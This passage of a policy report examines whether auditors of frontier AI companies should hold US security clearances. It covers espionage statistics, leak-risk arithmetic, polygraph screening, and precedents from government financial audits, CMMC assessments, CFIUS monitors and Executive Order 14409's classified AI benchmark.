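Across the whole period, 138 of the 209 people, or 66 percent, already had a clearance when they began spying. Most of them probably had no plan to spy when they applied for it. The Moynihan Commission, drawing on PERSEREC's data and on Project Slammer, a research program that interviewed imprisoned spies, concluded that few people join the government or a contractor intending to commit espionage. Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department's security institute, reports that none of the 30 spies interviewed had entered a position of trust with that intention. But the group was small and included only spies who had been caught and were willing to talk, and interviewers did not ask everyone the same questions.

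In exceptional cases, the government has unknowingly hired people who were already foreign agents. The commission named two, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, and more came to light after it reported. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers around 1978 and told him to look for a job with access to secrets, which he found at the State Department. Ana Montes trained in Cuba in 1985, before becoming the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on the country. The FBI caught Montes in 2001 and Myers in 2009. A foreign service that wanted an AI company's secrets might similarly place a recruit in an audit firm, where the staff would see several companies' systems.

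In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, written for the Defense Security Service, Heuer says that serious betrayal normally requires an opportunity, a motive, a way past the person's inhibitions, and a trigger such as a divorce, a debt or a perceived injustice at work. Initial vetting has limited power because the trigger may come years later. Heuer also found that about 75 percent of Americans with clearances arrested for espionage over the previous 20 years had either volunteered to spy or joined a close friend who had. Teaching auditors to recognize approaches from foreign agents would do little to stop volunteers.

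Detection is often slow. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, examines 148 cases up to 1998 and finds that a quarter of the civilian offenders spied for at least five years. About 17 percent were caught at their first attempt. These figures exclude spies who were never caught, so the true average time spent spying must be longer.

Some of the traits investigators look for are more common among spies. In the same database, 39 percent had foreign relatives, a much higher share than among cleared people in general. But in most of those cases the relative played no role in the recruitment, and the relative was usually in or from a friendly country. Having foreign relatives is therefore a weak predictor of spying, and a rule that excluded everyone with close relatives abroad would turn away many loyal people.

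### The chance of at least one leak

Even if each person is very unlikely to leak, the risk adds up across a large group. Suppose each person has the same chance *p* of leaking in a given year, and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's. The chance that one person does not leak is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* people leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

**chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

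Nobody knows *p* for AI auditors. The three values below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| People with access | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.6% |
| 2,000 | 18.1% | 86.5% | Over 99.9% |

If each person's chance of leaking in a year, *p*, is 1 in 1,000, for example, a team of 20 has a 1 − 0.999^20 chance of a leak that year, or about 2 percent. With 2,000 people, a leak is very likely. When the overall risk is small, giving a tenth as many people access reduces it about as much as making each person ten times less likely to leak. It is also much easier to check that a company has reduced access.

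The formula can also show how much auditors add to an existing risk. If 2,000 employees of an AI company can reach a secret and *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a leak in a year is 86.5 percent. Adding 20 equally trustworthy auditors raises it to 86.7 percent. Strictly vetting the auditors for clearance would do little to reduce the company's total risk if its own employees had the same access without such vetting. The auditors would add more to the risk if they saw something only a handful of employees could see, or if their firm's computers were easier to break into than the company's.

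Real leaks are not fully independent, because people recruit their friends and a scandal at a company could anger many people at once. This tends to concentrate leaks in fewer groups, so the formula may overstate the chance that any given group has a leak and understate how bad it could be.

### Why screening for spies produces false alarms

The obvious response is to screen more carefully. The difficulty is that when spies are rare, even a good test mostly flags innocent people.

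The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through an example for the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and gave the polygraph an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was generous, as the evidence suggested that real screening does worse. Examiners can set the test to be more or less suspicious:

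| | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the suspicious setting, the test catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about 1 in 200. On the lenient setting, 2 of the 41 people who fail are spies, or about 5 percent. The lenient setting misses 8 of the 10 spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly.

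The suspicious setting flags more loyal people for each spy it catches as spies get rarer. If only 1 employee in 100,000 were a spy, it would flag about 20,000 loyal people per spy caught. At an audit firm with 200 loyal employees, it would flag about 32 of them.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the department to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter some people and persuade others to confess, but advised using a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The department later reduced its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

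A background investigation uses more sources and ends with a human decision. Nobody has published a comparable table for it, but the same arithmetic applies. About 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so the process is much closer to the lenient setting than the suspicious one. It can exclude people with obvious problems, but most future leakers are likely to pass. A stricter process would reject many more loyal people for each leaker it kept out, and a small field like AI auditing could not easily replace those loyal people.

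### Do cleared people leak less?

Defenders of the clearance system can reply that known leakers are extremely rare. Herbig found 37 people who had clearances when they began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. The government had 3.2 million cleared people in 1993 and 4.2 million in 2019. If the average from 1990 to 2015 was about 3.7 million, roughly one cleared person in 2.6 million became a known spy each year. At that rate, 2,000 auditors working for ten years would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing a known spy.

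This is good evidence that cleared people rarely get caught committing serious espionage, but the true rate of betrayal must be higher because some spies are never found and many smaller leaks never reach a court. The Snowden and Martin cases also show how much one person can take. An AI company would worry about disclosures that would never appear in PERSEREC's database, such as an auditor telling a friend at a rival firm how a new model was trained.

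Vetting also may not be the reason the rate is low. Cleared people face long prison sentences, sign a lifelong secrecy agreement and work under monitoring, and most people wouldn't sell secrets anyway. If the government had granted the same 3.7 million clearances at random but kept the penalties and monitoring, the rate might have been somewhat or much higher.

The PERSEREC table is very weak evidence about what would happen if uncleared auditors had legitimate access to valuable secrets, even though uncleared people made up 43 percent of the latest group. Of the 62 uncleared people in the whole study, 22 worked with an accomplice who had or used to have access, and another 12 remembered or had kept secrets from when they had access themselves. A further 21 passed information that was not classified, and only five stole classified information.

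To settle the question, researchers would need leak rates per person per year for cleared and uncleared people with access to similarly valuable secrets. Employees of defense contractors and AI companies might be suitable groups to compare, if the same definition of a leak applied to both. Researchers would also have to correct for differences in detection, because a workplace that records every printout will find more leaks than one that doesn't. Companies may not disclose embarrassing leaks, so researchers would need confidential access to their incident records.

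A better study could use differences in strictness among adjudicators. If the government assigned borderline cases to adjudicators more or less at random, researchers could compare applicants who got a lenient one with those who got a strict one, and follow both groups into later jobs. But if 1 in 1,000 uncleared people leaked each year and vetting cut the rate by half, the study would need about 47,000 person-years in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The whole AI auditing field could not supply that much data in decades, so researchers would probably have to study more common events, such as minor security violations, and hope that these predict serious ones.

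Vetting probably screens out some risky people and penalties probably deter others, but there is no good estimate yet of how large either effect is.

### The theft of the vetting files

The records the government collects to vet people for clearances can themselves be stolen. A breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which the government disclosed in 2015, exposed background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials attributed the theft to China.

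The files included completed SF 86 questionnaires, which a foreign intelligence service could use to identify people with access to secrets and find ways to pressure them. Many intelligence officers could not change the facts in their files, including their fingerprints.

The attackers used login details stolen from a contractor that did background investigations. They copied the investigation files in the summer of 2014, and the agency did not discover the intrusion until April 2015. Vetting could not have prevented the theft, because it did not depend on a cleared employee's betrayal.

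Records on AI auditors who applied for clearances would go into a similar database. At present, anyone looking for people with deep access to several AI companies would have to piece together a list from published announcements and social media. A vetting program would put their names and weaknesses in one place. Clearing auditors would create this risk even if every one of them turned out to be trustworthy.

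### Espionage against AI companies

Foreign governments already have good reasons to want what auditors would see. In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer over a listening device in a company conference room. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Justice Department alleged he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The case is only an accusation so far, but it concerns the same kind of trusted insider as in the contractor cases.

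Several major leaks of US classified material came from contractor staff who held Top Secret clearances. In 2013, Edward Snowden, who worked for Booz Allen Hamilton at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance programs. Harold Martin, who also worked for Booz Allen, was arrested in 2016 for keeping a large quantity of classified material at home, and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. Reality Winner, an employee of Pluribus International, sent a news outlet a classified NSA report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, and was sentenced to five years and three months in 2018.

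Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, adds that the company warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies have an interest in describing such threats to investors, since a warning can protect them from later lawsuits, but they are also paying to counter them. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Salaries mostly range from $200,000 to $500,000, according to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs that Ma cites.

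The companies are building some of the same safeguards as the defense program without government involvement. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps other employees out of the building that houses its most advanced AI work. Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risk. The Financial Times learned some of this from people familiar with the companies' plans. This suggests that the measures do not stop staff from talking to reporters, although the companies may have approved the conversations.

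Audit firms could be easier targets than AI developers, and a foreign intelligence service that could not get past Anthropic's 33 new hires might try its auditors instead. INSA, a trade association for intelligence contractors, warned in a 2025 paper that smaller technology companies and universities are vulnerable to foreign use of insiders because their awareness and resources are limited. It also argued that foreign governments have relied more on recruiting people as US cyber defenses have improved. INSA's members sell security services and so benefit from such warnings, but the reasoning fits a small nonprofit with access to several frontier AI developers and no counterintelligence staff.

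## Private auditors the US government already vets

The US government already relies on private auditors to review sensitive material. Accounting firms examine the books of intelligence agencies, cybersecurity assessors inspect the networks of defense suppliers, and outside monitors check that companies with foreign investors keep the security promises they made to get a deal approved. The government vets each group differently, and only the accountants routinely need clearances.

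| | Accountants at defense and intelligence agencies | Cybersecurity assessors | Foreign investment monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | Usually the agency's inspector general | The supplier, from an approved list | The company, with government approval |
| Who pays | The government | The supplier | The company |
| Vetting | Clearances for staff who see classified records | A Secret-level investigation without a clearance, plus a foreign ownership review | Case-by-case approval, sometimes with a clearance |
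| What the public sees | Audit opinions, though secrecy can move or remove figures | The list of approved firms, but not their findings | Very little |
| Are there enough? | Probably, but nobody publishes a count | More than enough for current demand, too few if every supplier applied | Unknown |

### Accountants inside intelligence agencies

A US law reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3108* requires six intelligence bodies, including the CIA and the NSA, to have a full financial audit every year. They can use internal auditors or an outside firm, and their chief financial officers send the results to the congressional intelligence committees.

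The Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, is responsible for the department's main audits. (The office appears as both DoD OIG and DoW OIG because the department adopted "Department of War" as a second name in September 2025.) According to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*, the inspector general must hire outside accountants for the department's major components and choose them for their qualifications, independence and capacity. The managers being audited therefore don't pick the auditor. As a government body, the inspector general's office can also sponsor the firm for a facility clearance if the work requires one.

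The National Reconnaissance Office (2016), which builds and operates US spy satellites, has released part of an audit report that shows how a cleared team works. The agency's inspector general hired PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, to audit the agency's accounts for fiscal 2014, then checked the auditors' independence and monitored their progress. PwC's report on the agency's internal controls was marked Secret and carried a further marking for satellite intelligence, so the auditors who wrote it must have had clearances.

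Even these accountants did not see everything, because the inspector general's staff tested some transactions themselves to keep the most sensitive programs within a small circle. The staff gave PwC the results to include in its audit. PwC gave the accounts a clean opinion, meaning it found them fairly presented in all important respects, but that opinion rested partly on the staff's tests. An AI company might suggest the same arrangement for its most secret models, with an internal team running the tests and the auditor accepting the results. The auditor would then need good evidence that the internal team was independent of the people who built the model.

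The public learned about the arrangement only because someone filed a freedom of information request. The agency released the report in August 2016, 21 months after PwC signed it, and blacked out the total value of the accounting errors PwC had found. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2017) shows that the agency used a different firm, Kearney & Company, for the following year's audit. At least two firms could therefore supply suitable staff.

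Access does not guarantee a useful result. NSA OIG (2024) reports that the accounting firm it hired could not give an opinion on the NSA's fiscal 2023 accounts (a "disclaimer of opinion") because the agency could not supply enough evidence for some large balances. The disclaimer is a good sign for the auditor's independence, since the firm declined to endorse the government's figures even though the government had hired and vetted it.

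The Defense Department as a whole has the same problem. DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) reports that more than 1,600 auditors worked on the department's fiscal 2025 accounts, which received another disclaimer. It was the eighth in eight years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer counts 26 audits of separate parts of the department, but the inspector general's report covers only the 22 unclassified ones. The other four probably cover the department's four intelligence agencies. If so, the public gets much less detail about the audits that most resemble work under a clearance.

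Neither report attributes the failure to slow or missing clearances. The inspector general found 26 material weaknesses (control problems serious enough to let a significant error through) and sorted them into management, information technology and accounting. Some assets, including parts of the F-35 fighter program, were missing from the proper records. AI auditors could face the same problem. If a company kept no reliable record of how it tested a model, even an auditor with complete access would have little to check.

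### Private accountants and contractors' bills

Private firms also check what defense contractors charge the government. A law for fiscal 2018 required the Defense Contract Audit Agency to use them to help clear a backlog of "incurred cost" audits, which examine whether the government should pay the costs a contractor claims. The agency chooses and pays the firms.

*DOD IG Evaluates Incurred Cost Audits by Non-Federal Auditors* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the inspector general examined 16 of these private audits and found that 11, or 69 percent, did not meet government auditing standards. In eight audits the accountants had not collected enough evidence to support their conclusions, and in four their sampling was inadequate. In all 11 they had failed to ask the contractor's managers about relevant lawsuits or investigations.

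The Defense Contract Audit Agency replied that the audits did have sufficient evidence, according to GAO, which did not judge the dispute. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non-Federal Auditors* (2025) lists its recommendations as unresolved because the agencies concerned disagreed with them. Sixteen audits are also a small sample. But GAO found that the department's selection process had helped ensure that the firms were qualified, so if the inspector general is right, qualified firms still did poor work. Vetting auditors does not remove the need to check their work, and a background investigation is even weaker evidence of competence than a professional license.

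Financial auditors compare a sample of past transactions with agreed, written accounting rules, so two competent firms should usually reach similar conclusions. AI auditors have to predict how a model will behave in situations that may not have occurred yet, and they have no equivalent rules for deciding whether the model is safe enough.

### What agencies can leave out of public accounts

In August 2016, as the Defense Department prepared for its first full audits, it warned the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets the government's accounting rules, that following some of them would expose classified information. The board responded with FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018), or SFFAS 56. It lets federal bodies change their public accounts in three ways:

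1. They can move an amount from one line to another, or omit a required disclosure, if their net results and net position stay the same.
2. They can leave an organization out of one body's accounts and put it in another's, even if this changes the totals.
3. They can make other changes that the board allows in separate interpretations, which may themselves be classified.

An agency that spends $900 million on equipment, including $200 million for a secret listening system, could report $700 million for equipment and add the other $200 million to its research costs. The amounts reported for equipment and research would both be wrong, even though the total would be correct.

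An agency that alters its accounts under these rules must not reveal that it has done so. Every federal body's accounts carry the same general notice that the rules allow such changes, whether or not it has made any. Some of the 17 commenters on the draft wanted agencies to say when they had altered their accounts. The board refused because readers could then work out which agencies had something to hide, and could spot a new secret program from the year the notice first appeared.

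A properly cleared auditor learns whether and how the agency has used SFFAS 56, and can see the supporting records in a secure setting. Accounts altered under SFFAS 56 still count as following accepted accounting principles, so they can receive a clean opinion. FASAB's *Classified Activities* explains that a classified interpretation is available only to people with the right clearance and a need to know, so an uncleared accountant could not read all the rules.

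The board's chairman defended SFFAS 56 as a "practical solution", according to Government Executive's *Accounting Authority Finalizes Policy for Withholding Classified Budget Numbers* (2018), while critics wanted full transparency about secret spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs* objected that agencies could move accounts around in potentially misleading ways. The board mainly argued that without the standard, some agencies might have to classify their accounts entirely. That is a real risk, but the compromise leaves the public unable to tell what a clean opinion covers.

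AI auditors will also have to withhold some information from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report, and give the full version to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators. A visible redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. If an AI company could secretly move a model's failures from one category to another, its safety report could be worse than no report, because users would rely on wrong figures.

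### The exemption for listed companies

SFFAS 56 applies only to federal bodies. The Securities Exchange Act requires companies with publicly traded shares to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls, but Section 13(b)(3) makes an exception for national security. Congress added this exception in the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*.

The exception protects a person who departs from these accounting duties while cooperating with the head of a federal agency responsible for national security. As enacted, it has several conditions:

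- The agency head must issue a specific written directive, using authority from the president.
- The directive must set out the facts that justify it.
- It expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.
- The agency head must keep a file of all directives and send the congressional intelligence committees a summary every October.

In May 2006, President George W. Bush delegated the president's role to the director of national intelligence. Shareholders cannot know whether a company has received a directive. For example, a satellite manufacturer could record a payment for an intelligence agency under a misleading description without investors or the press finding out.

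The exception covers only bookkeeping and accounting controls and does not give companies general permission to deceive investors. It also does not specify what a company's outside accountants should do if they find a directive or an unexplained transaction.

These accountants are in some ways a closer precedent for AI auditors than the firms that inspectors general hire, because their client is a private company. Even with clearances, they may lack the government purpose required to read a classified contract, but they can often check unclassified invoices and payments instead. If those records left too little evidence about a large part of the business, ordinary auditing standards would require them to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor would find it much harder to work around a restricted model, because financial records don't show what the model can do.

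### Cybersecurity assessors for defense suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program is the largest of the precedents. It covers defense suppliers that handle controlled unclassified information, the government's tier of protection below classified. Suppliers that handle the more important information need an outside Level 2 assessment, which checks them against 110 cybersecurity requirements (DoD OIG, 2025). The supplier chooses and pays an authorized assessment firm.

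The program's regulation, 32 CFR Part 170, sets rules for the firms and their staff. An assessor fills in the SF 86 and goes through the same tier of background investigation as an applicant for a Secret clearance, but a favorable result does not give the assessor a clearance. The Defense Department arranges the investigation, so the assessor does not need a classified contract or a facility clearance. For people ineligible for this investigation, the department decides whether another form of vetting is equivalent.

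The assessment firm must disclose its foreign ties on Standard Form 328 when DCSA asks, and DCSA reviews them using the same factors it uses for a facility clearance. The firm has 15 business days to report any change in its answers. It must also pass a Level 2 assessment of its own network by government assessors. This last requirement would make sense for AI audit firms too.

The regulation bars assessors from taking part in a supplier's certification if they helped it prepare as consultants in the previous three years, to keep them from grading their own advice. It does not remove the conflict of interest that comes from suppliers paying their assessors, since a supplier can still choose a firm with a reputation for being easy to satisfy.

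The department delegates much of the authorization process to a private accreditation body, the Cyber AB. DoD OIG says firms must meet 12 requirements before they may begin work, but Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the department had not effectively implemented the procedures for ensuring that firms were eligible.

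The public can look up which firms are allowed to do assessments, but the results go into government systems that not everyone can access. A supplier's customers may therefore know that it has a certificate but not how narrowly it passed.

### A surplus of assessors that could become a shortage

In March 2026, 103 firms were authorized to conduct assessments and at least 80,000 companies were expected to need a Level 2 certificate, or nearly 780 companies per firm, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software. Payam Pourkhomami, the head of a cybersecurity company, told ExecutiveGov that only about 1 percent of roughly 100,000 companies had obtained the certificate.

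Many assessors have had too little to do, although these numbers suggest a severe shortage. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that firms completed 125 certifications in February, about 8 percent of their capacity of 1,496. ISI, which sells help with compliance, blames suppliers that are not ready. Many of these suppliers want advice and practice assessments first, which takes up assessors' time, and an assessor who helps a supplier prepare cannot certify it for three years.

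If all 80,000 companies became ready tomorrow, the same firms would need about 53 months to certify them at their February capacity of 1,496 assessments a month. At February's actual pace, it would take about 53 years. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, so keeping all 80,000 companies certified would require about 2,200 assessments a month. That is about 50% more than the firms could manage in February, so the surplus capacity would become a shortage. Phase 2 of the program, scheduled to begin in November 2026, was meant to increase demand by requiring outside certification in more contracts.

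Training more assessors would have done little to increase certifications in early 2026, though it may matter later. Frontier AI auditing may instead face a shortage of auditors, because its few clients might all want an audit at about the same time and the work takes rarer skills than checking a supplier's network.

CMMC is a good model for auditing how well an AI company protects its secrets. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* and sketched three for AI developers. Private assessors would do periodic security audits in two of them, a scheme for companies that sell AI to the government and an industry-run certification program. The third would have a government regulator and independent government tests of whether attackers can break in, and they thought it would give the best protection against foreign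 states. They also thought the government could give AI developers more access to its personnel vetting programs without setting up a full regime.

Security is only one of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine, along with deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A fixed list of 110 requirements suits computer networks fairly well, because assessors can check whether a company encrypts its files or limits its administrators' access. AI auditors need to choose some of their own tests, because a company could prepare for tests it knew in advance. Their conclusions may also go out of date within days or weeks of a change to the model, while a CMMC certificate can last three years.

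### Monitors of foreign investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Department chairs, reviews foreign investments in US companies for risks to national security. It often approves a deal on conditions set out in an agreement with the companies. For example, a foreign buyer might promise to store Americans' data in the United States and keep its own staff from accessing it. In the mid-2020s, CFIUS agencies oversaw more than 200 sets of these conditions.

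Many agreements require the company to hire an outside monitor, who watches compliance continuously, or an outside auditor, who checks it periodically. The company usually proposes a candidate and pays for the work, but the government agencies responsible for the agreement can reject its choice. Officials generally look for relevant experience and no earlier ties to the company or its investor, and they may require US citizenship. The monitor needs a clearance only if the job involves classified information. Much of the work concerns customer data, source code or access to buildings, which are sensitive but unclassified.

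A monitor usually has no seat on the board, unlike the outside directors who carry out some remedies for foreign ownership of cleared companies. Congress has also tried to keep monitors from siding with the company that pays them. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 requires CFIUS to ensure that an outside monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the parties, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. Monitors still have commercial reasons to keep clients happy, but they also have reasons to please the government, because officials can turn them down for future work.

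The public sees less here than in either of the other cases. The law keeps companies' filings with CFIUS confidential, the agreements are rarely published in full, and the committee's annual reports give mostly totals. In 2024 the Treasury took the unusual step of naming T-Mobile as a company that had paid a penalty, of $60 million, for breaking its agreement. It said that T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly, but did not say what the data was. Outsiders can't tell from such notices how often monitors find problems or whether there are enough good monitors, and CFIUS has no public register of monitors.

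Demand for monitors may also fall. In February 2025 the White House announced that it would stop using complex, open-ended agreements for investments from adversary countries, and that conditions should generally be actions a company can complete by a set date. Agreements limited to such actions leave a monitor with less to do.

CFIUS shows that officials can approve an auditor for a single job without a standing clearance, even when the client is a private company. The work resembles only part of an AI audit. Monitors check records such as login histories and visitor lists to see whether a company has kept specific written promises. They could probably also use records to confirm that an AI company had run the safety tests it promised before releasing a model. But to judge whether those were the right tests, they would need to understand the model well enough to know what could go wrong.

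## Whether and how a frontier AI audit firm could be cleared

A security clearance would not give an auditor access to most of what a frontier AI audit examines. A developer's model weights, training records and source code are normally its own property and not classified, so the developer can refuse to show them even to an auditor with a Top Secret clearance.

Standard Form 312, the nondisclosure agreement that cleared people sign, does not protect the developer, because it is a promise to the US government about classified information. If a cleared auditor copied a company's weights and sold them, the company would have to rely on its own contract with the auditor and on trade secret law, which prosecutors used against Peter Williams for selling hacking tools. The auditor would probably lose the clearance too, since Guideline K covers proprietary information, but only after the weights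 had been sold.

The government does not clear people to reassure AI developers about their auditors. A sponsor has to show that someone needs classified information, and a purely commercial audit involves none. A developer might still reasonably prefer auditors with clearances, on the theory that the government has already looked into their debts and foreign ties.

### Which audit tasks need a clearance

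Some parts of an audit do touch government secrets.

| Audit task | Clearance needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Examining weights and training records | No | They belong to the developer, which decides who sees them |
| Checking how the developer protects its models from theft | Usually not | Its own defenses are unclassified, but government intelligence about its attackers may not be |
| Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge against Restricted Data | Yes | The Atomic Energy Act controls the data |
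| Running the government's classified cyber tests, or reading the results | Yes | The tests and the pass mark are classified |
| Examining a model on a classified network | Yes | The network and the data on it are classified, even if the model is a commercial one |

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. This information is restricted as soon as it exists, without any official having to classify it.

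To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb, an auditor asks it technical questions and then must check whether the answers would work. Checking them takes knowledge of real weapons, so an uncleared auditor can report that a model answered but often can't tell whether the answer was dangerous. If the answer was correct, the auditor's transcript might itself be Restricted Data. The courts have never settled how far the Atomic Energy Act applies to information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

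The Code of Federal Regulations also has a separate category for "critical nuclear weapons design information", which reveals how a bomb or its components work. A thorough test would deal directly with this material. The government has done such tests itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. It later gave the company a list of warning signs in a form its technical staff could use, and Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter for nuclear questions. An audit firm could check a filter against a list like that without a clearance, though it would have to trust that the government's list was complete.

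Auditors will likely give more attention to models on classified networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, in which President Trump told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. A model on these networks may start as an exact copy of the commercial version, which an auditor can examine elsewhere. If an agency then trains it further on classified documents, the new version may be able to reproduce them, so its weights could become classified too. Tests of the commercial version would be weak evidence of how the modified one behaves.

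### Executive Order 14409

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which made part of the government's own AI testing secret. The order gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

The first was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, including how well they could help an attacker. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The second was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government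 choose together. Section 3 of the order, which contains these provisions, does not authorize any mandatory license for new models.

The voluntary part is limited, because developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The article quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of a technology policy institute, who objects that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

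Suppose a developer tells its outside auditor that a new model fell well below the government's threshold. The auditor cannot check this without a clearance, and the developer's staff cannot show the auditor a classified assessment. The auditor can run other cyber tests, but readers of its report will not know whether the results agree with the government's. The order lets officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". An audit firm could argue that it does research, but officials would decide whether sharing was appropriate.

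### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmark and that the threshold is also secret, but that nothing in the order classifies the framework itself. When asked about this, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

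Some of the framework's content has leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources briefed on a White House meeting, who said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework on September 1 (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

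Even the government's unclassified testing has become less visible. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, used to publish some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Senator Budd raised these press reports in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

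There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which techniques the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The administration has given much less reason for withholding the framework. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside input or something else (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

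Most critics ask for partial rather than full disclosure. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail of the benchmark should be classified, but argues that the government should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a designation, the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA director follows to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the voluntary framework and develop it openly. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right backed the letter, according to Semafor.

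The critics have the better case on the framework. Under the order, the framework should contain rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property for the government's access to unreleased models. Audit firms need very similar rules and could have copied the government's if those had been public.

### Clearances for cryptography research

Reuters reported on December 6, 2026, that the NSA was considering whether to require people in the AI industry to have US clearances before they do sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency was also considering limits on how far commercial users can use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption, and a rule giving it the first look at any significant code-breaking result. The story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies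 on two anonymous sources, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment.

At the agency's request, Anthropic paused such research in October and Google in November, according to sources cited by Geo News, and OpenAI has paused its own. The reason is that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed, as the NSA and US technology companies announced on December 2. Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, cites Axios as reporting that the AI companies had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption. OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when" in this area.

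Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts also think the controls would hurt national security. Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but a delay of a few months could still be worthwhile if banks and software companies used it to move to stronger encryption.

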